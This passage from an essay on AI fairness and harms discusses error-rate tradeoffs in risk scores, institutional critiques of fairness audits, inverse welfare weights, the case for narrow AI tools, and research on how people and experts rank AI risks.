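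| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

Harmless members of group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as high-risk as harmless members of group B, although the flags are equally reliable for both groups. The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep 70% of that group's flags correct, but the tool would then miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) says that equal reliability and equal error rates are compatible only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

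More data or a better algorithm can shrink the gap but will not close it as long as the tool makes mistakes and the base rates differ. Kong argues that the dispute is about which inequalities are wrong, and that no measurement can settle it. ProPublica's test measures who bears the burden of mistakes, and Northpointe's measures whether people with the same score have the same risk.

Knowing what a flag leads to makes the choice easier. If it leads to jail, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because a wrong flag takes away someone's freedom. If it leads to an offer of extra nursing, a wrong flag wastes some of a nurse's time, and the greater concern is the patients the tool misses. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a clinic but not in a courtroom.

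The base rates may also be wrong, because courts have records of arrests, not of every crime. If half of each group reoffends, but police catch all the reoffenders in group A and only three in five in group B, the recorded base rates will be 50% and 30%. A tool could then pass Northpointe's test on these records while exaggerating group A's risk relative to group B's.

### A fair model in an unfair institution

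Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning but became disillusioned with the subject. He now thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, he argues, people could still object that courts were jailing defendants for crimes they had not committed, or that defendants could not challenge their scores.

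*On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* argues that predicting that a loan applicant will probably repay has no effect until the bank's own rule turns the prediction into a decision.

Narayanan's best example is hiring software, some of which scores applicants on recorded video interviews or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists at a German broadcaster tested one video tool and found that adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face raised the score considerably.

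A useless product can pass a bias audit that tests for equal selection rates. A coin toss, for example, would reject about the same share of men and women, and of every racial group.

Employers mostly use these tools to screen low-paid workers, such as shop and call-centre staff, and rarely the psychologists and engineers who build them. People with low incomes therefore mainly bear the burden of performing for a machine that may measure nothing. No standard fairness test detects this, because each test compares only the people inside a single system. Auditing every call-centre tool in the country one at a time would still leave out the engineers who didn't have to use one.

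Kong discusses a similar case at Uber, where a study found that female drivers earned less than men because of differences in experience, speed and location, and concluded that discrimination was not responsible. Narayanan and his co-authors replied in their textbook that harassment by customers may drive women to quit sooner, and that fear for their safety may keep them out of lucrative areas. A pay formula that treats everyone alike can still pay women less because of these disadvantages.

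Narayanan concedes that fairness testing has had some successes. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening job applications that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool that may have flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. The hospital risk score is another example, since changing what it predicted removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients in the manufacturer's data. He goes too far if he means that a model's statistics are generally poor evidence of harm, because the hospital score's statistics revealed a serious problem that nobody in the hospital had noticed.

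He explains more convincingly why such successes are rare. Companies will often adjust a model, which is cheap, but they resist offering explanations and appeals, which need staff and so use up the savings that made automation attractive. Some disputes are also political. In 2016 an investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. A statistical test can't settle how far a shop should go to offset a country's history of segregation, which is a question for public debate.

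Looking at the whole institution also reveals options outside the scope of a model audit. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under some conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by better predicting who needs help. For example, a charity with $1 million to give away in $1,000 grants could spend $200,000 on a model and make 800 grants, 90% of which reach people in serious need. Or it could skip the model and make 1,000 grants, 75% of which do. The charity would target its grants more accurately with the model, but would reach 720 people in serious need instead of 750.

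Institutions are much harder to study than models. An analyst with the right data can compute false positive rates in an afternoon, but finding out how a score affects a court system may take years. It makes sense to run the quick test first, as long as nobody treats a pass as permission to deploy.

### Measuring inequality and power

Kasy and Abebe offer a more formal version of this criticism. They describe a decision-maker who selects people according to "merit", which in their paper just means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. The decision-maker wants to maximise

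E[*W* × (*M* − *c*)],

where *W* is 1 for people it selects and 0 for everyone else, *M* is merit and *c* is the cost of selecting someone. If it predicts a yes-or-no kind of merit perfectly and selects everyone worth the cost, everyone it selects has merit, whatever group they belong to. Predictive parity then holds automatically. An employer with a perfect model passes the test simply by maximising profit, and the test never asks why one group had less chance to become productive.

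They also object that fairness tests measure only how the algorithm treats people, not how it affects inequality in the wider population. Their other objection is that the tests compare groups with each other but don't measure inequality within them. For example, a city could give 50 men and 50 women training that raises their pay by $5,000 a year. If it picks people who already earn $40,000 over people who earn $15,000, it treats the sexes equally but increases inequality among both men and women.

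Their first proposed remedy is to estimate an algorithm's effects. An auditor would choose an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as income or time in jail, and compare its distribution with and without the algorithm. This requires data on people's lives after the decision, including people the algorithm never scored, and few deployers collect it.

As another remedy, Kasy and Abebe propose asking who chose the objective and working backwards from a set of decisions to the values that would justify it, which they call inverse welfare weights. If an agency helps one person gain $1,000 instead of helping another gain $2,000, its choice makes sense only if it values a dollar for the first person at least twice as highly as a dollar for the second.

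The adoption formula can be read in the same way. In the invented example, a welfare agency gained $12 million from a fraud tool that cost claimants $15 million. An agency that knew both figures and went ahead would be acting as if a claimant's dollar were worth less than 80 cents of its own. This weight doesn't prove what officials think, since they may not know about the losses. But it gives critics a specific number that officials have to explain, rather than a vague complaint about priorities.

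This approach also works where fairness tests fail. Detaining every ethnic group in Xinjiang at the same rate would have passed such a test, but the weights would still show that the authorities gave the detainees' freedom almost no value.

### The case for narrower tools

Some researchers see narrow AI as the solution to today's problems with AI. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* argues that the industry should build more tools for specific tasks instead of putting everything behind a chat interface. A chatbot typically gives one confident answer without showing the alternatives. Because asking it is so easy, people may gradually stop working things out for themselves. Some also confide in it or come to depend on it.

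A task-specific tool leaves more work to its user, who still has to frame the problem and interpret the result. A weather model, for instance, produces a forecast and does not act as a companion. The paper also favours building systems from separate parts with defined inputs and outputs, so that an auditor can test each part and an owner can replace one that performs badly.

The argument is persuasive for people who use these tools themselves, but much less so for people on whom others use them. The paper classes the loss of "agency and autonomy" as largely irrelevant to task-specific AI, which is reasonable under its definition of that category. But when an insurer relies on a predicted length of stay, the patient loses a good deal of control over where she will recover, even though she never uses the software.

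The comparison uses AlphaFold and a weather model, both scientific tools, as its examples of task-specific AI. It puts automated decision systems in a separate, broader class, which it links strongly to problems with transparency and contesting decisions. So it compares chatbots with some of the most benign narrow tools. A fraud score or a face search also does one narrow task, and would look much worse.

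The paper lists deepfakes as largely irrelevant to task-specific systems, yet it also describes websites that do nothing except turn photographs into fake nudes. Narrowing a tool to that task leaves only the harmful use.

The paper says that task-specific AI only partly avoids harm to workers, concentration of power and damage to the environment. It adds that narrow tools built on the same few companies' computers, data and labour would reproduce many of the same problems. One of its policy proposals is to use public contracts to reward transparent tools. This could help the people affected by the tools, as well as their users, if the contracts also required a way to appeal.

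Narrowness limits what can go wrong. A program that only matches faces won't become a lonely teenager's companion or make up a legal precedent, and it is easier to test because each result can be compared with a right answer. These are good reasons to prefer a narrow tool when a job needs doing, but they don't show that it does. Capability and harm were only weakly linked in past incidents, which suggests that a modest tool can still do great damage when people use it carelessly.

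### Do fears of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords likewise said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that the focus on existential risk reflects the worries of wealthy countries and neglects people in poorer ones who are already suffering.

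Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

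Doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the last experiment, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

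One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, doomsday headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the many effects they were testing, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, showed no such drop.

That is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and very weak evidence about the people who control budgets and legislation. Although people can worry about two things at once, a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between welfare offices and AI laboratories.

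In some institutions, the harms of narrow AI compete for attention with those of advanced AI, but this is not inevitable. The international AI safety reports have left out most harms of narrow AI. California, however, passed a law restricting automated denials by health insurers and another on the most advanced models within about a year of each other.

### What 272 experts fear

Specialists do not divide neatly into two camps either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings.

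The experts named the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). Several of these concerns include things that narrow systems already do.

In a separate rating of severity, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, affordable safeguards, the number of risks at or above 10% fell to five.

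These probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey. Small changes in the scores could also reorder the top five risks, which all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

This kind of severity scale also gives more weight to large disasters than to common injuries. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, with a recovery bill of more than €5 billion, would count as "severe" on the financial scale, one level below catastrophic. A wrongful arrest that leads one person to lose a job and a home would rate very low, even if similar arrests happened every month. The survey is useful for deciding how to prevent disasters, but it wasn't designed to show how much attention smaller harms deserve.

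Its findings on who is exposed apply to both. Experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public who are subject to AI decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned affected people little or moderate responsibility for preventing harm, and most of it to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. The paper warns that those developers have weak incentives to be careful when other people bear the losses. It suggests liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules, which could all raise *s*, the share of the harm that falls on whoever caused it.

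Such measures could help with both narrow and general AI, as long as they apply to the right organisations. A law that covered only developers of general-purpose AI would have applied to xAI over Grok's image editor, but not to Optum, the Dutch tax authority or the police in Jacksonville Beach.
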